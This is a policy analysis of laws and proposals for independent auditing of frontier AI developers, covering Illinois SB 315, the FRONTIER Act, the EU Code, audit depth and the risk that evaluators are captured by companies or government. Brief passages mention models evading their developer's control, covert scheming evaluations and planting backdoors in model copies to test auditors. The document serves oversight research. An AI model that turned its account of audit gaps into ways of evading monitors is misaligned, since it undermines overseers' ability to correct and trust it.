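Members of Congress disagree about which agency should test AI models, but Illinois has assigned part of that work to private auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also require audits and add licensed assessors for the very largest companies.

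What such a law can achieve depends on what the outside evaluator must assess. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, or judge whether that framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability before release, and its staff do so with fifty easy tasks. The company would pass a compliance audit because it did what it promised. An assessor judging adequacy could object that fifty easy tasks reveal little about what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

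Compliance is much easier to audit than adequacy, because the auditor can compare a written promise with written records. Deciding whether the promise is adequate takes technical judgement and a view on how much danger is acceptable, which experts dispute. But if an audit covers only compliance, a developer can make it easier to pass by promising less.

### Illinois checks promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Like California's law, it applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the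 thresholds, whichever is later.

Under the Illinois law, a developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased weights. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so an accountancy firm with no AI specialists would not qualify. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, describe any failure to comply and recommend improvements. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company set its danger thresholds at the right level.

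SB 315 requires the developer to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The auditor can therefore read passages hidden from the public version of a framework, though the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor may also run the model if that is reasonably necessary to check compliance. However, test records would usually be enough to check a promise to test each model before release. The law's mandate for access to documents is thus fairly strong, but its mandate for access to models is weak.

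The developer chooses the auditor, but the auditor must be independent of the developer, and the audit report must describe how the auditor handles conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators could ask for it later.

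Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to hire an auditor counts as a violation. An unfavourable report does not itself incur a fine. But a developer must follow its framework, so a report describing a serious departure from it gives the attorney general evidence of a violation, whereas California's attorney general gets no such report.

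### The FRONTIER Act asks both questions

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The details below come from the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which Trahan is now rewriting.

The bill sorts companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Because the revenue threshold for large developers is so low, the bill would cover a heavily funded laboratory that sells very little, which SB 315 would not.

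Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the findings. The auditor would have a right of access to staff, systems and documents, though the developer could require the auditor to read material on its premises and restrict note-taking. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not make the audit easier to pass by writing a weak one.

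Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to continually assess whether their safeguards are good enough. The IVO would examine models that the company uses only internally as well as those it sells, so it would cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype, which the bills on pre-release testing would probably have missed.

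Under the unusual standard for "good enough", a developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Read literally, the standard could allow a model with expected benefits of $50 billion despite a 1% chance of it causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The standard also requires safety specialists to forecast a product's benefits, and the most detailed forecasts will come from the company selling it.

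The bill gives IVOs "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for their work. Developers may impose security rules, but these must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a developer materially limits an IVO's access, the IVO must describe the limit in its report, so readers could tell whether a check found no problems or was never done.

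The access clause doesn't mention model weights, versions without safeguards or fine-tuning, all of which matter for finding hidden abilities. An IVO would have to argue that access to each was reasonably necessary. The EU's implementing regulation, by contrast, lists weights and employee-level access. If the developer refused, the Attorney General or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could seek a court order and a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A lawsuit might take longer than the six months between reports.

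### What happens to an IVO's report

An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Suppose it finds on 1 March that a company's monitoring of its internal agents is inadequate. The IVO must send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate changes before the government sees it. By 15 March the company must describe what it will do about the problem. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. By 31 March the company must send the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

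If the company's redactions look excessive, the Under Secretary can review them at the request of federal or state officials. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check whether another assessor would reach the same findings. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report the change within seven days of recognising it.

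The company could still reject the IVO's recommendations. It must respond to them, but the bill doesn't list ignoring them as a punishable violation. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make some recommendations binding. Otherwise a company could publish its refusal, accept the bad publicity and keep selling the model. A refusal that also broke the company's own promises might violate the framework rules.

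This arrangement leaves the decision to restrict a model with the government, which may matter in a dispute over how much public power Congress can give to private bodies. It also means that a developer could release a model between IVO reports, or after a bad one, unless the Commerce Secretary intervened.

The IVO requirement might also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity received a licence. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the first suitable IVO got its licence in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin.

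### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use with or without a referral. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now or will soon, even if the disaster itself is not close. That reading could give the Secretary wide power over any model that poses a serious, unresolved danger, although a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

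The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after warning the company and giving it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too immediate for that, the Secretary could skip the warning but would have to explain why in writing. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

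A provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only with a new finding. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before any extension.

Judges could not review the provisional order before a final one was in place, except on constitutional grounds. A company could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. These limits let the government act quickly when delay would be dangerous, but a mistaken order could also deprive a company of its main product for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

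Violating an order could lead to a fine of up to $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. People who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by moving customers to a near-identical version.

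The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under it, Lutnick's June order against Anthropic would normally have required a warning, written reasons, the chance of a hearing and conditions for lifting it. But officials might avoid these requirements by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign nationals. Companies could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure, and a court would have to decide the officials' real reason.

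### State laws and whistleblowers

The July bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers. Its ban on state audit rules expressly covers any requirement to give an auditor access to a model, its weights or its training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and set rules for AI that their own agencies buy.

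The July text does not delay the start of this ban, but it would give large developers a year before they had to publish a framework and hire an auditor under federal law. So states could apparently lose the power to enforce their laws up to a year before the federal duties took effect.

Trahan's new version would replace the ban with a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would still apply, according to a summary she published on 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

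A developer could meet both a federal minimum and a state audit requirement with one audit a year. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a designated federal standard if that standard matches the state's rules on risk assessment and independent audits. The developer must declare that it is relying on the federal standard, and breaking that standard then also violates Illinois law. This addresses part of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of rules, but only in states that copy the provision.

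Trahan will probably have time to revise the bill, although its supporters would like it to pass soon. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that none of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

The July bill also does not protect employees who report problems, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says an earlier draft had strong whistleblower rights covering the whole industry. Under the new bill, any member of the public can confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary, but an employee who does so could still lose their job. This also weakens the audits, because an auditor with a right to interview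 staff learns little if the staff are afraid to answer, as one former OpenAI employee says old colleagues now are.

### Anthropic's bill and Cantwell's framework

Anthropic's draft bill also relies on private evaluators. Developers could pay these registered evaluators, who would periodically assess both a company and its frontier models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays an October 2026 Politico report. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

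Anthropic's draft would start the 72 hours at the end of the assessment, while the FRONTIER Act would start them when the IVO determined that the danger existed. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that discovered a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment might therefore not have to report it until the assessment was over. Anthropic's list of dangers is also shorter. It covers biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that evade their developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and several crimes that a model might commit without human oversight.

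The two bills differ most over who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend it, and no other federal body could do so. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model first and go before a judge later. Anthropic's preference is understandable, because it lost its best models for weeks to an order that no judge had reviewed. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but only if officials can explain a technical danger convincingly that quickly. If the evidence was classified or unclear, the model would stay on sale during the arguments.

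Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also override certain state laws. In June the company had said that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if this bill counts as strong.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework for legislation, not a bill, on 7 October. According to MeriTalk, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before releasing covered models. Government testers and independent experts would also test systems continuously. Developers would have to give the auditors, testers and experts the access they need to assess risks and investigate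 serious incidents.

Cantwell's auditors would have an easier job than an IVO, because NIST would have already decided what counts as adequate. They could check compliance without relying on the company's own promises. But NIST would have to write useful standards for a technology that changes every few months, and a strict checklist could be obsolete within a year. The check before release would make her plan closer to a release gate than the FRONTIER Act is, though the framework doesn't say what would happen to a model that failed. The right of access she proposes after serious incidents would help investigators who find, as METR did at OpenAI in August, that the company has excluded important questions.

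Now that Democrats have won the Senate, Cantwell may chair the committee again. She would then have considerable influence over whether the Senate follows Trahan's approach or her own.

### The evaluator duty in the EU's Code

In the EU, the duty to hire evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which applies only to developers that sign it. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own testing. The Code allows two exceptions. A developer may go without outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier model that has been through the process. It may also go without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

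The exception for similar models saves scarce evaluators from repeating their work on every minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, so a mistake in its own tests could keep out the evaluators who would have found it. The Frontier Model Forum's advice has the same weakness. The Commission can check the exception for a failed search more easily, because it can ask whom the company approached and when.

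Under the Code, evaluators have to test the model, while an Illinois auditor mostly studies the company. The Code's requirement of "appropriate" access also leaves more to negotiation than the FRONTIER Act, which names records, staff and systems. In August the Commission asked developers what access they gave evaluators, and their answers may show how they have interpreted "appropriate".

### How deep each regime could go

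*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing these duties. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 instead describe the access an evaluator gets in a single evaluation. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so some of them have an interest in demand for this work.

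| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface; some internal information | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; internal documents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
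| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 auditors could detect most attempts to hide a problem. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company may be lying, such as when verifying an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term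 goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 with substantial investment, and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

The next table shows, on this scale, the deepest audit that each regime's wording would support. Many real audits would be shallower.

| Regime | Deepest audit it would support | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | AAL-2 for the company's procedures, but below AAL-1 for its models | Auditors have no clear right to test a model |
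| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | AAL-2 | Auditors judge only whether the company kept its promises |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Between AAL-2 and AAL-3 | The company hires its IVO and may limit access for security |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Uncertain, probably AAL-1 or AAL-2 | Assessments are periodic |
| EU Code of Practice | AAL-1, or AAL-2 if the developer agrees | Evaluators focus on a model, often for about 20 working days |

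Cantwell's plan for continuous testing could reach AAL-3, but it isn't yet detailed enough to judge. An IVO's continuing role and its access to staff, records and internal models are similar to those at AAL-3. However, AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors and payment from someone other than the company being audited. A single IVO hired by the developer would meet neither condition.

One weakness of Illinois's penalties is that a first violation costs at most $1 million, about the estimated cost of a basic AAL-2 audit. A company that skipped the audit might save nearly as much as it paid in fines, although a second violation could cost three times as much and the bad publicity would cost more still. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that refused to hire an IVO could owe $1 million a day. A very large developer spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even a $5 million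 assessment would add about 0.15% to its costs.

### Paperwork and the threat of losing a licence

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". The risk is greatest for compliance audits, because auditors can complete them by checking a company's records against its promises. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, said at the December panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Standards from these bodies would make audits more consistent, but a certificate like Anthropic's for ISO 42001 shows only how a company manages itself.

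Records are another weak point. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill would require companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it doesn't expressly require companies to record their safety decisions as they make them. An auditor might therefore have to rely on an explanation written months later. METR had a similar problem with the incomplete transcripts at OpenAI.

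Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that an IVO would have more to lose than an ordinary auditor. To get a licence, it would have to submit its tests and methods to the Under Secretary and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete, the IVO lost its independence, or models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The non-profit Fathom praises the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers. If licences were hard to get and keep, IVOs might compete on the quality of their methods as well as price.

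This works only if someone discovers that an approval was wrong. Suppose a lax IVO approves five companies whose models each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. On average, it would take about 20 years for a disaster to expose the IVO. The Under Secretary's power to order repeat assessments matters more, because a second team could find the errors before anyone was hurt.

The rule on failed approvals also has an exception that could create more paperwork. An IVO would keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and could show that the company had not carried it out. A cautious IVO would therefore have reason to list every weakness it could think of, and the most serious ones could be overlooked.

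Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except when its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and they could not sue over property damage. Without immunity, few organisations might risk approving a model that could do billions of dollars in damage. But the immunity means that IVOs would have to be deterred from careless work mainly by the threat of losing their licence, rather than by the fear of lawsuits that deters other auditors.

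Illinois's attorney general can pursue a developer that skips an audit, but the state does not license auditors, so it has no similar way to bar one that does careless work. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary that power but no dedicated funding to use it. The fees it would charge developers would cover only the cost of running a public register, so Congress would have to separately fund the repeat assessments and the staff to order them.

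## Who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and who is able to do the work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license assessors, but each developer would still hire its own. A legislature could instead name one body in the statute, have a regulator assign an evaluator to each company, or have one chosen at random. Whoever chooses and pays an evaluator can drop one whose findings are unwelcome, so who chooses and pays can matter as much as the depth of access.

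### Four ways to choose

| Method | Example | Main benefit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute names one body | The NSA in the American AI Security Act | Every company faces the same tests | If that body is weak or under political control, every review suffers |
| The government licenses a pool and the developer chooses | IVOs in the FRONTIER Act | The developer can pick the right specialist | Developers shop for lenient evaluators |
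| A regulator assigns the evaluator | The experts the European Commission may appoint | Developers can't shop, and officials can match skills to the risk | Officials favour certain evaluators or companies |
| The regulator draws at random | Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | Neither side can pick a friend | The evaluator may have the wrong skills |

Shopping for an evaluator can distort results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five licensed evaluators has an independent 80% chance of finding it. A developer that must use one evaluator will get a clean report 20% of the time, while one that can consult all five and publish only the most favourable report will get a clean one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). Few developers would have time to hire five teams before a release, but a developer that learns which evaluator tends to miss things can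 get the same advantage by hiring that one every year. A duty to disclose every evaluator a company has engaged, including those it dropped, would reveal that it had consulted several, but not that it had chosen one for its tendency to miss flaws.

Having a regulator assign evaluators stops companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it gives officials discretion. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar in capability to Fable 5, yet only Anthropic received an order restricting its model. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, though he has no proof of the motive. An official who chose evaluators could favour a company much less visibly, by sending it a lenient team. Published criteria and written reasons for each assignment would make this harder.

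Choosing the evaluator by random draw removes that discretion but requires a large pool of qualified evaluators. If only two of eight licensed evaluators can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, a draw from all eight will pick an unsuitable one 75% of the time. The regulator could draw only from those two, but if one is ruled out because it worked for the developer last year, only one candidate is left.

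### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these choices comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in Gujarat, where the state had since 1996 required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay a private auditor every year.

The old system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of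 plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while independent checks found that 59% did.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a reformed system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
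- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, who falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the trial. Auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

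Average pollution from plants in the reformed system fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the fall was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

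The trial introduced the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, a higher fee encourages plants to pay auditors extra on the side. Even with checks, auditors who are not randomly assigned have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee doesn't cover the work. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that the bonuses helped by themselves.

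### How far the trial applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The trial is still a warning about any scheme that relies on licences and rotation while the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, because Gujarat's rules already required both licences and rotation. It does not show how often AI evaluators would file false reports, because their conditions can differ from those in Gujarat, where auditors competed on price for small jobs and the regulator barely looked at the results. METR, by contrast, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, and other researchers read its reports closely.

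Back-checks would work better for AI in one respect, because a developer can freeze a copy of a model so that two teams test exactly the same thing, whereas a factory's emissions can change in the days between two visits. But it would be harder to decide which team was right. In Gujarat both teams used the same instruments and procedures, while two AI teams may get different results because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Paying evaluators to agree with each other would discourage them from using unusual methods, which can find problems that standard methods miss.

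A missed flaw is easier to judge, because if a second team finds a working backdoor that the first team missed, nobody needs to argue about which team was more accurate. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this with AI by planting a backdoor in a copy of a model and giving the copy to a licensed evaluator, which would measure the evaluator's skill without waiting for a disaster.

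Because there are few AI developers, routine checking costs less in total, but there are fewer reports to select from at random. The trial's first year involved 42 audit firms. If five very large developers each received two reports a year, back-checking 20% of the reports would mean two repeat assessments a year, and each developer would face one every two and a half years on average. At $2.5 million for each half-year's assessment, the repeats would cost $5 million a year. With so few reports, a regulator might do better to repeat part of every assessment.

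Two other differences matter for a legislator. First, the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial did not test a levy on the companies under inspection. A levy could still keep the important protection that no company can raise, cut or withhold its own evaluator's pay. Second, Gujarat's regulator punished heavy polluters, and about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the trial. Honest reports led to cleaner water because plants expected the regulator to use them. Honest reports about AI would change less under a law like Illinois's, which attaches no penalty to an unfavourable finding in itself.

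### CAISI's leadership and money

CAISI is an obvious candidate if Congress wants to name a single American tester, but its recent leadership turnover shows how vulnerable such a body can be. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within about three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who already led the parent institute, NIST, became acting director in August. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

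CAISI has also moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

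Critics told the news agency that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to Trump might bring CAISI more attention and money. Neither report contains evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders are now less likely to notice if someone does, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI's joint finding with UK AISI on Kimi K3 still became public in July.

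Good tests may also have little effect on decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them in June, but that the results had little influence. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million and Sexton puts it at $15 million, and both are right. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Congress appropriated $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

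IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to carry out every task the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million. A bill from Representative Obernolte would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. These estimates are mostly based on voluntary testing, so a compulsory review of every frontier model would probably cost more.

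### UK AISI's resources and its place in government

UK AISI has more money and staff than CAISI. The British government's 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The ratios differ because the Associated Press uses the $10 million figure for CAISI's budget and Transformer uses the $15 million figure. Transformer adds that UK AISI has more than three times the staff, and that developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. These reports are an imperfect measure of what each institute finds, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may do more of its work in secret.

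Public funding also gives the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) some independence from the companies it tests. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, so it can run large experiments without asking a developer for credits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting leading technical staff even though it pays less than private companies. They add that it still depends on developers' goodwill for access to models, which gives the companies leverage over it that a large budget does not remove.

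UK AISI's leaders have close links to government and industry. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI and once led OpenAI's governance team. These links help explain why ministers listen to UK AISI, but it is part of the government, not an independent watchdog. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and raise concerns about new models privately, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article that favours a larger role for the institute. A minister could keep a worrying result quiet more easily than the article's praise suggests.

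The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British MPs, has proposed separating testing from enforcement. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards. It proposes a new regulator, distinct from UK AISI, that could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. UK AISI still couldn't punish anyone, but developers might trust it less because its findings could reach the regulator.

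### How many private evaluators there are

Private evaluators could spread the work and reduce the dependence on one government, but there are few of them. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the four organisations with agreements to assess OpenAI, are among the best known. Apollo's assessment of whether models work covertly against their developers will take six evaluators four months. Two such assessments a year at each of five developers would occupy 20 people full-time. Assessments of biological weapons, hacking and safeguards would each need their own specialists.

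Governments must do some of the work themselves. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some private staff can get security clearances, but large-scale private work with classified material is difficult, and in the most sensitive areas impossible. They also warn against overestimating how much testing needs clearances. An evaluator can measure how well a model helps with laboratory methods or troubleshooting, which matters for biological risk, without seeing classified material. Representative Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the clearances to replace a government review. His argument is therefore strong for nuclear weapons, weaker for much of biology, and has little relevance to tests for deception.

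To make private evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments fund them through grants, accredit them, and act as brokers between them and the developers. Grants encourage new methods and let several teams repeat the same work, but they give governments less control over quality. Evaluators also come to depend on whoever awards the grants instead of on a company.

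On 15 July 2026 the EU's AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says that evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants in the July meeting asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change.

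The scores would apply to evaluators that developers hire themselves under the Code of Practice. The European Commission kept the experts it appoints for its own evaluations out of the workshop because separate rules apply to them. Developers would still choose their evaluators, but a low score would make a convenient choice harder to defend to the AI Office.

If the Office adds the two criteria into one total, an excellent technical team could make up for earning most of its income from the developer. A separate minimum for each would prevent that, but strict minimums could shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make it easier for developers to use the Code's exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and don't find one. The Office could start with low minimums and raise them as more evaluators enter the field.

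Existing evaluators may also shape the standard to suit themselves. The Office chose participants partly for their experience in testing models, so some of the organisations advising on the scores may later be scored too. It could hardly have found the necessary expertise elsewhere, but a new entrant with an unfamiliar method might score badly on criteria written around what established teams do.

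### Capture by industry and by government

An evaluator is captured when it serves a company or a politician instead of the public, and the usual worry is about companies. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so almost every one would be a large client for an evaluator.

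The hope of a job at the companies they judge may also influence evaluators. Governments accept help from developers too. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). That is about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The initiative is separate from UK AISI, but a government that relies on those credits may be slower to press the same two companies for access.

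A government can capture an evaluator through appointments, budgets and secrecy. If it controls the only tester, it can suppress a finding about a company it favours or use a review to punish one it dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, which would make either abuse harder to spot.

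Collin Burns's removal can be read as a response to industry influence or as political control. Burns had worked at Anthropic, so a White House worried about industry influence could defend removing him as a way to keep a company's former employee from judging its models and those of its rivals. Transformer attributes the move partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which makes it look like political control. The two can also work together, since moving CAISI into the White House could give the industry more influence over its findings if the president listens to business leaders.

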